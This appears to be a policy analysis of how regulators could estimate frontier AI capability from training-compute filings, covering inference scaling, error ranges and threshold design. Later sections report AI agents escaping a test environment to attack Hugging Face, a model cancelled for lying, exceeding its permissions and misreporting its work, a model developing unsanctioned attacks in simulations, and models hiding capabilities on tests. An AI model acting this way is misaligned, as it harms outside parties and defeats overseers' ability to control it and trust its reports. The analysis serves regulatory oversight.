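A finished model can perform better still if its owner spends more compute on each task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or a scaffold. Companies limit how much of this they offer customers because it is expensive, but their own staff can spend whatever a task is worth.

Suppose the sample model writes 10,000 tokens per answer. One answer then takes 8 × 10^15 operations, at two operations per active parameter for each token, and 10,000 answers take 8 × 10^19, less than a millionth of the training compute. The developer's 50,000 chips could produce the 10,000 answers in about 16 seconds at 10 per cent utilisation, at a cost of $330 to $670 using the earlier chip prices.

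If the model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Finding the successful attempt is easy if the task is to write a program that breaks into a test computer, because running the program shows whether it works, but much harder if the task is to write a laboratory procedure, which somebody would have to carry out.

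A model tends to fail at the same problems repeatedly, so its attempts are not independent. On a task called BoxNet, the base model tested by Cheng and colleagues succeeded in 3.8 per cent of single attempts. If it had the same chance on every problem, it would solve practically all of them in 1,024 attempts, but it solved only 34 per cent. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures rose to 9.9 and 51 per cent. On many mathematics tests, the same kind of training raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts. The gains from reasoning training and repeated attempts can therefore overlap, and an analyst who multiplied them would often overestimate the model's capabilities.

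Ord gives a rough exchange rate from a 2023 Epoch AI report. Ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, though the benefit often levels off after the inference budget has grown by a few factors of ten. If the sample developer's staff use 100 times the inference budget of a standard test, their results could correspond to 9 to 100 times the pre-training compute, or 1.1 × 10^27 to 1.2 × 10^28 operations. An older result in the survey by Davidson and colleagues is consistent with this rate. Given 1,000 times as many attempts, a small version of AlphaCode, a programming model, beat a version trained with 100 times the compute.

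*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, on a test made up of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 per cent with another harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The training compute was the same for both scores. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. The higher score is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know what a developer's staff can do, because those staff would use the company's own software.

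Results on unsolved mathematics problems are similar. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) counts two solved on a fixed budget and a reported five across all attempts. These numbers are too small for the ratio to mean much, but a fixed-budget test would have missed some of what people had already achieved with more attempts.

Neither comparison gives a compute-equivalent gain. The attempts on the mathematics problems had no common budget, and a score of 99.9 per cent is so close to the maximum that almost any gain would be consistent with it.

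### Turning inference compute into a better model

A developer can also use a large amount of inference compute to improve the model itself. Ord explains this with AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with a network that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Searching ahead through many possible moves made its play much stronger but took much more compute. After each set of 25,000 games against itself, the program trained the network to predict the moves chosen by the search. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

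After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055. Much of the ability that had once required a lot of inference compute was now in the parameters.

If the same cycle worked for language models, a company could make an in-house model considerably more capable without outsiders noticing. The final model would not need an unusual amount of compute to run, so its price and the length of its answers would not reveal how it was trained. In October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made this work for language models, and he lists several ways it could fail, such as gains levelling off after a few rounds. A regulator could look for it by asking whether a model had been trained on those of its own answers that used the most compute, and how many times.

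### Why large pre-training runs still matter

Training compute can understate the capability of a model that uses a lot of compute at inference. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. The smaller model would be below both the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and California's threshold of 10^26. A person who wanted help with a single dangerous task might be able to pay for that much inference, even though nobody could offer it to millions of customers.

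Yet Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. A model with a large training run can also use more inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with both. A smaller model may also plateau long before it catches up.

Experiments on reasoning training support the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with a lower loss after pre-training did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed a similar pattern. As the total compute budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, in one case from 5 to 32 per cent, though pre-training still took the larger part.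 These models are far smaller than the sample model, and chess has exact rules and a small set of moves, so the percentages may not carry over.

Zhang and colleagues also tested open-weight models released after their original ranking closed in March 2025. The best scores on the hardest competition mathematics problems had risen mainly among models with a lot of pre-training compute, with little sign of improvement among the smaller ones.

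A high compute figure is therefore still good evidence that a model could become very capable, but a low figure is weaker evidence that its capabilities are limited, as the student distilled from the sample model shows.

### Additional fields for a filing

To make these corrections, a regulator would need information that the sample filing lacks.

| Field | What the regulator could do with it |
|---|---|
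| Operations, chip-hours and dates for each stage after pre-training | Separate old pre-training from new reasoning training |
| Scores before and after post-training on the same tests | Calculate the compute-equivalent gain for each skill |
| Pass rates during reinforcement learning, by type of problem | Predict the end of a run and see whether it is levelling off |
| Types of problem and how the developer checks answers | Identify training in dangerous skills |
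| Teacher models, their training compute and the share of synthetic data | Judge a student by its teacher |
| Reward models and the compute spent on running them | Find work missing from the main total |
| Scores at several inference budgets, with tools and harness named | Estimate what a larger budget would add |
| The largest budget staff have used on one task | Decide how far to extend that estimate |

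A developer would need little compute to supply the scores at several budgets. For 200 problems with 1,000 attempts at each, the sample model would need 1.6 × 10^21 operations, about 0.001 per cent of its training compute. The regulator could then compare the results for one, ten, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the score has stopped rising by 100 attempts, more attempts would probably add little. If it is still rising at 1,000, the highest score in the filing is only a lower limit on what the company's staff can get from the model.

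## Combining the corrections and testing the estimate on real models

To compare the sample model with other models, an analyst multiplies its pre-training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and by the gain from post-training and use. The errors in these three numbers together amount to about half a year of progress at the leading companies.

### The combined error

| Input | Range | Midpoint | Error either way |
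|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute | 8 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Efficiency gain since October 2023 | 27 to 216 | 76 | Factor of 2.8 |
| Gain from post-training and use | 5 to 20 | 10 | Factor of 2 |

These inputs are illustrative. A factor of 1.5 is close to the typical gap between the two methods of estimating compute, and the efficiency range is based on a yearly gain of 3 to 6 times. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited a gain of 5 to 20 times for post-training. Each midpoint is a geometric mean, so the top and bottom of the range differ from it by the same factor.

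The midpoints multiply to about 9 × 10^28 operations at October 2023 efficiency. Multiplying the three error factors gives 8.5, but the estimate would be that far off only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel. To combine them, the analyst squares their logarithms, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(0.18² + 0.45² + 0.30²) = 0.57, and 10^0.57 ≈ 3.7

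The estimate therefore runs from about 2.5 × 10^28 to 3.4 × 10^29. This range assumes that the errors are independent, which is generous. If a developer left its synthetic data out of the filing, for example, the analyst would probably underestimate both the compute and the benefit of post-training.

Most of the error comes from algorithmic efficiency. If the regulator knew the compute exactly, the combined error would fall only from 3.7 to 3.5, so a closer audit of the chips would hardly improve the estimate.

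Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. If efficiency also improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year. At those rates, a factor of 3.7 corresponds to about five to six months of progress. The regulator could then say only that the sample model matches the best models from some point within a nine- to twelve-month period.

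A wider range for efficiency makes the result much less useful. Over three years, Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 for the yearly efficiency gain by itself makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of 125 in either direction, or about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

Comparing the sample model with another model from late 2026 removes the correction for shared progress and cuts the error to a factor of about 2.2. But the analyst still doesn't know how far this developer's methods are from the shared trend. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread within one company, which is a factor of about 6.4 either way. Including it raises the error to a factor of about 7.6, or seven to nine months. The spread may be smaller for runs as large as the sample model's.

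### Counting post-training twice

The calculation above also counts some of the benefit of post-training twice. Ho and colleagues based their sixfold yearly efficiency gain on test scores that post-training had often already raised, so the correction of 216 includes some of that benefit before we multiply by a further 5 to 20.

An analyst can instead multiply the correction of 27, which comes from losses and covers only pre-training, by a separate gain of 10 for post-training. This gives 3.2 × 10^28 operations. Using the correction of 216 with no separate post-training gain gives 2.6 × 10^28. The two results are close partly by luck, since a post-training gain of 20 would double the first. Both are about a third of the original 9 × 10^28.

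Counting post-training twice therefore inflates this estimate about threefold, which is nearly as large as the combined error. Unlike the other errors, double counting always makes the model look more capable. An analyst who uses the score-based correction can still adjust for staff giving the model more attempts or better tools than it gets in a standard test, because the scores don't include that benefit.

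### How quickly a dangerous capability can appear

Whether an error of five or six months matters depends on how much models can improve in that time. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced two months later, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No other frontier model had done so, according to the Anthropic document quoted in *How good is Mythos?*, and the task would take an expert more than ten hours.

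An estimate with an error of five months could not have distinguished between these two models. A regulator might have concluded from the filing that the new model was about as capable as the best models of early 2026, which would have been consistent with both results.

The change was less abrupt than these results suggest. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Chance may also explain part of the difference. If both models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests without causing a catastrophe after its release.

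If the 32 steps are independent, raising the success rate per step from 93 to 96.3 per cent increases the share of completed attacks from about 10 to 30 per cent. No estimate from a filing is precise enough to distinguish between those two per-step rates.

### Does more compute mean a better model?

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 after what was probably a smaller run, and other models also break the expected order. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 operations, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. These were the largest published estimates of their time. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which ranks models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score based on nearly 40 tests), lists neither model as a record-setter.

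Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as pre-trained on more data than any other model to that point, but not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that other companies were using better methods than xAI. A regulator who received filings for all three models would have seen the largest numbers in xAI's filing and might have given Grok 4 the most attention.

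The sample run used less than a third as much compute as Grok 4, so ranking by raw compute would place the sample model, finished in late 2026, below Grok 4, which is from mid-2025.

Over a wider range, compute predicts capability much better. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on two tests rose with compute, although newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto likewise found large differences in how efficiently model families turn compute into capability. Denain's trends omit many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

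A published correlation between compute and the Capabilities Index would show how far a regulator could rely on a ranking. In a study of how test scores relate to one another, Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute and release date. But the coefficients it reports are correlations between individual tests and the index, with a median of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96, so they do not measure the effect of compute.

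A coefficient for compute could partly reflect better methods, because the largest training runs are also the most recent. Compute data are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Those are the models most like an unreleased one. Epoch AI has inferred some models' compute from their test scores, so using those figures to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular.

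The differences between the top models on the index are smaller than the error in an estimate from a filing. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index. At that pace, an error of five to six months equals six or seven points. The estimate could not have ranked these three models or shown which was better at software engineering.

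### Compute estimates for closed models in 2026

Public estimates for the closed models of 2026 are mostly guesses based on hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its data still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest runs by then would have used about 3 × 10^27 operations. That month, Epoch AI also launched a database that estimates how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It covers companies as a whole, so it does not show how much compute went into any one model.

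*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained the model with around 10^27 operations. He based the guess on the company's overall supply of compute. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar calculation and gets 1.3 × 10^27 operations. It assumes that the run used 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s, for three months at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would have performed about half as many operations. The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because both start from the compute the company could have used rather than the compute it did use.

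OpenAI has disclosed slightly more about GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says its training was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, but he declines to discuss the model's size or architecture. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that training took 90 to 120 days.

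These numbers are enough for a rough hardware estimate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, or twice that with 8-bit numbers:

- Low estimate (16-bit, 20 per cent utilisation, 90 days): 100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.2 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^26
- High estimate (8-bit, 60 per cent utilisation, 120 days): 100,000 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.6 × (1.04 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^27

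The range is about eightfold, or a factor of 2.8 either way, compared with a factor of 1.5 for the sample filing. A filing that included the number format, utilisation and dates would remove most of this uncertainty.

The reported training cost of $500 million to $1 billion adds no independent evidence, because Infobae calculates it from the same number of chips and days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Press reports can also confuse the units. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) at one point applies the Nvidia chief executive's figure to server racks, which hold 72 of these chips each. Anyone who took that literally would overestimate the compute 72-fold.

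Brockman adds that much of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, meaning work to make the model behave as intended. Such training counts towards the total but may add little capability, so even an exact total would need to be broken down by purpose.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, a straight line through the company's best earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

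If Greenblatt's guess is right, the model's compute was roughly on the industry's long-term trend, and a forecast from the compute figure would have missed most of the increase in capability that led Anthropic to withhold the model. The forecast would still have counted as correct, because the miss would have been within the combined error.

The jump may instead have come from a training run that was unusually large for Anthropic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. In that case, filings for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have shown a sharp rise in compute and given the regulator a reason to investigate. Anthropic attributed the jump to human efforts but did not share details. If the cause was an unpublished method, the regulator would have had no warning from the compute figures.

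Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the same line. A regulator who knew only the company and the date could have misjudged either model by several months of progress.

Testing provided much more specific evidence. Besides the network attack, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. Even test scores were consistent with a wide range of real-world ability, though. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used them to predict the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It predicted 16 hours, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from the jump on the index and predicted 87. METR later put the figure at 16 hours or more, but its tasks could not reliably measure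 anything longer, so the result does not settle which forecast was better.

### The research model in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". The public does not know how much compute went into that model.

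With a compute figure, a regulator could have inferred that the model was probably strong at programming and most other subjects. A list of its reinforcement learning problems might have shown training in cyberattacks. Neither would have been enough to predict that a group of agents would leave the test environment and attack another company. The attack also depended on how well OpenAI had isolated the environment, what the agents were trying to do and how closely staff were watching them. With no internet connection, the model could have been just as capable without harming outsiders.

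The attack was direct evidence of the model's ability, but that evidence came too late to protect the victim. The attack also shows why a regulator should ask how a company uses an in-house model as well as how the company trained it, because a filing about the training run would be the same whether staff ran one copy of the model or a thousand.

### The model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts

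In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. There is no public compute figure for this model either. A regulator with a full filing could probably have predicted that the model would be excellent at mathematics, but a predicted test score would not have shown its unusual ability to do research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, the company's best public model, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A better model could score at most two points higher, however much better it was at research.

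If the proofs are correct, the manuscripts are a kind of evidence that a standard test can't provide, but a regulator couldn't calculate a success rate from their number alone. To estimate how the model would do on a new problem, the regulator would need to know how many problems it had attempted, how much inference compute it had used on each, how much human researchers had helped and how someone had chosen which results to publish. A much weaker model with an enormous inference budget might produce a few impressive results of the kind that a stronger model might produce routinely.

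### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The company had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). In one test, it tried to use a tool or service without permission, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

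OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for this version. If the company made it by giving GPT-6 Astra more reinforcement learning, the filing for the new version might have looked almost the same as Astra's. The regulator could reasonably have expected a somewhat more capable model from that filing, but not a less honest one, because no scaling law relates training compute to whether a model respects its permissions.

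As models improve, their results on conduct tests sometimes get better and sometimes get worse. Origo reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra kept to more safety restrictions overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some measures worsened again with GPT-6.1. But in a simulated environment, British government testers found that GPT-6 Astra developed and tested an unsanctioned attack in 38.8 per cent of cases, more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model may follow most restrictions and still break an important one more often.

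OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle, which may partly explain why, in tests, it sometimes went too far in trying to finish a task. This persistence could raise its score on a long test, but it could also make the model more likely to exceed its permissions. An analyst who predicted only the score would miss that risk.

OpenAI may still use the model's base for further training, according to Origo. The regulator would have to test any later model built on that base to find out whether the new training had corrected its behaviour.

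## Deciding what a regulator may do with the estimate

A regulator can use a filing to choose which models to examine, to decide which developers to examine first, or to find that a model is dangerous. Examining a harmless model wastes some staff time, but halting one can make its developer fall behind the leaders, because the best models are so close in capability. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, while the leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the leading models gain 0.2 units in four or five months.

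### The case for a first filter and its critics

According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small companies. They would match the strictness of a rule to the quality of the measure behind it, so a crude measure should trigger only light duties that leave the final decision open. A regulator could still require precautions such as tighter security, as long as the developer could drop them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. The EU similarly requires online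 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, although a user count does not show that a platform does harm.

In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, says that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because evidence closely links the measure to the harm, as with low birth weight. Cohere sees no such link between compute and risk, and worries that thresholds would draw attention away from present harms.

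Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's evidence is strong against using compute to judge danger, but much weaker against using it to choose whom to question. Cohere's more serious objection is that a compute filter can miss capable models, but its examples are weak. Llama-3 8B does outperform the much larger Falcon 180B, but that comparison is of parameter counts, not compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

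Better evidence came a few months later with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the small o1-mini outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, had a threshold of 10^26 operations and would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

Dean Ball had already argued that thresholds suit only a modest purpose. His essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares them to standard units such as the kilogram, which made trade easier for states to oversee. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after o1 appeared, he accepts them as a way to get four well-known companies to talk to the government, but expects them to fail for anything that imposes real costs. A fixed threshold catches more small companies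 as chips get cheaper, but raising it lets through efficient models that match last year's best.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind, takes a position between these. It says pre-training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. The proxy has been growing less reliable since, although pre-training remains a primary driver of capability. This is more a reason to supplement the compute figure with tests than to drop it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that scaling made AI development unusually easy for governments to follow, since they could track a few scarce resources and roughly predict what a run would produce.

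Heim has continued to work on the measure and co-authored the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues on how the EU should count compute. Ball has moved further from it and now prefers rules based on the company, an approach he set out with Ramakrishnan.

A compute threshold can still be worth having as a filter, though the critics are right that compute cannot establish danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a regulator hardly needs a threshold to identify them. The threshold is more useful for finding a developer that nobody was watching, or for learning that a familiar one has begun an unusually large run.

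### Setting priorities among developers

A filing is less helpful for deciding which of the leading developers to examine first. An estimate based on it can be wrong by five or six months of progress, more than the gap between the best and tenth-best models in late 2025. Effective compute does not solve this. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it, because outsiders lack the access and agreed methods to measure it.

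A regulator could therefore use compute to separate the leading companies from the rest, then rank those companies on other grounds. A company whose in-house model can launch training runs or reach outside networks deserves attention before one that uses a similar model to summarise documents. A company whose reinforcement learning included exercises in breaking into computers also deserves earlier attention.

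A regulator will need to rank models for examination. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If a thorough examination took four people a month, examining them all would take 34 to 102 person-years.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one model in five has a certain dangerous capability. A high compute figure is twice as likely to come from such a model as from a harmless one. A direct test is ten times as likely to be positive for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. To update the probability, the regulator multiplies the odds by these factors:

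- Before any evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent.
- After a high compute figure, they are 2 to 4, or 33 per cent.
- After a positive test alone, they are 10 to 4, or 71 per cent.
- After both, they are 20 to 4, or 83 per cent.

These probabilities do not show how many dangerous models a filter misses. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 have the dangerous capability. A strict filter selects 60 per cent of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the others, so it misses 80 dangerous models. A looser filter, with a lower compute threshold, selects 90 and 45 per cent, so it misses 20. A model selected by either filter has a 33 per cent chance of being dangerous. The direct test is positive for 75 per cent of the dangerous models and 7.5 per cent of the others.

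| Policy | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model above the strict threshold | 0 | 120 | 240 | 80 |
| Strict filter, then test | 360 | 90 | 18 | 110 |
| Looser filter, then test | 540 | 135 | 27 | 65 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 50 |

If the regulator restricted models based on the filing alone, two out of three restricted models would be harmless. Testing the selected models first removes most of these errors, but the strict filter still misses more than twice as many dangerous models as testing everything would. The looser filter misses only 15 more than testing everything, for little more than half the work. A threshold that only triggers testing should therefore be fairly low.

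A low compute figure is also only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Of the 640 models below the strict threshold, 80 have the capability, so the probability that a model has it falls only from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the test's errors do not depend on compute. If the models with the most compute are the best at recognising a test and hiding what they can do, a negative result is less reassuring for the models that the filter selects.

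### False alarms and misses

A regulator might compare the harm a dangerous model would cause with the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the model has a 33 per cent chance of being dangerous, restricting it makes sense when the harm is more than twice the cost. At 71 per cent, the harm needs to be only 0.4 times the cost. If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage and a restriction costs $100 million, the filing seems to justify a restriction at either probability.

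But on those numbers a probability of 20 per cent would also justify a restriction, so the regulator would have to restrict every model without reading any filings. The comparison is wrong because it leaves out the option of testing first and treats harm as certain if a model has the capability. Harm also depends on who can use the model and how closely anyone monitors it. A test is far less disruptive than a long restriction, so the main question is what could happen during the test. That risk can justify a temporary precaution, such as limiting an in-house model's access to outside networks for a few weeks, but not an indefinite halt.

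False alarms can be common even with much better evidence than a filing. Ho and colleagues built a detector that uses many models' test scores to find sudden accelerations in AI progress. In artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the conditions. They recommend using it only alongside other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

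Too many false alarms also lead to misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments have few people with the technical skill for this work, so a rule that covers too many models takes those people away from the most worrying ones.

Proposals for halting a model require much stronger evidence than a filing can provide. Anthropic has sent members of Congress an early draft of a federal bill, one of several competing proposals. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to ask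 a federal judge.

The policy framework behind the bill, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, includes an even stricter option that would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on a listed violation, such as a missing report or a finding of significant danger in a risk assessment or outside evaluation. Under that rule, it could use an estimate from a filing to ask questions, but never to support a penalty. The agency would regulate Anthropic, so the company has an interest in how strict these limits are.

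### How developers might adapt

Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game, because a developer that trains with fewer operations usually gets a weaker model. Tests are easier to game, since a developer can choose which ones to run or train a model to do badly on them. Compute's advantage over tests shrinks when developers can replace pre-training with distillation, reasoning training or more inference compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens or hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the compute threshold.

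Developers could also exploit the counting rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that excluding recomputed results and abandoned branches of training would let them leave out substantial parts of development. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases. A model might keep learning while people use it, so nobody could say when training ended. Or a company might use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold, and no operation count would show the earlier model's contribution.

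A developer can hide a run from cloud providers by dividing it among several data centres. If the sample developer used four sites, each would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations of pre-training. No site would have to report the developer under a rule that covered only customers using more than 10^26 operations there, although the developer's own filing should still give the full total. Ball describes this problem but considers such training technically difficult and does not expect leading companies to use it for evasion.

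Developers' incentive to adapt depends on what regulators do with the compute figure. Few developers would redesign a training run to avoid sending a notice, but some might to avoid a halt. If regulators based restrictions on the figure, it would probably become a worse guide to capability.

### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

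Such a trigger covers all of a company's models, including those it never releases and those trained with little compute. It also lets a regulator ask about matters outside any model's filing, such as how the company protects unpublished methods or guards against sabotage by staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. The danger comes from using them together, so each could look acceptable in a separate filing.

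A company-based rule also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or using. Regular reporting suits an in-house model that engineers keep adjusting. Anthropic's version would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering in-house models if they are substantially riskier than those the company offers to customers.

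A spending threshold doesn't measure what a particular model can do, and it can miss small developers. The sample developer would be above the proposed $1 billion line if pre-training took a tenth of its research compute budget, as assumed earlier. If pre-training took 22.6 per cent, as estimated for final runs at MiniMax, the budget would be about $640 million to $1.3 billion, and whether the developer crossed the line might depend on salaries and other costs. An outside company that distilled the sample model for a few million dollars would not be covered.

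Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few large developers. They accept that a company-based trigger may be inadequate if many small developers can build dangerous models, though they think the leading companies would still need one. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, with Scott Singer as lead writer, also treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open design question. Ball advised on that report and now works at OpenAI, which any such rule would cover.

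### Developers' own forecasts

Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, forecast when they will reach a higher tier of risk. These forecasts can draw on the evidence outsiders most lack, including unpublished methods, results from small runs and plans for later training. They can also give a regulator warning before a model exists and can be tested.

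The forecasts may be poor even if developers are honest. In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged predictions of dangerous capabilities highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much. General trends can also change. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They forecast that in October 2028 models will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

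A developer that expects stricter duties at the next tier also has a reason to predict a late date. The regulator can discourage this by keeping a record of forecasts and outcomes. If a company forecasts that it will reach a tier in eighteen months and gets there in five, the regulator should give its next forecast less weight and ask the company what it missed. A few forecasts are not enough to measure a company's accuracy, so the regulator can also ask it to predict ordinary test scores and check those predictions after every run. The main drawback for the developer is that dated forecasts reveal its plans.

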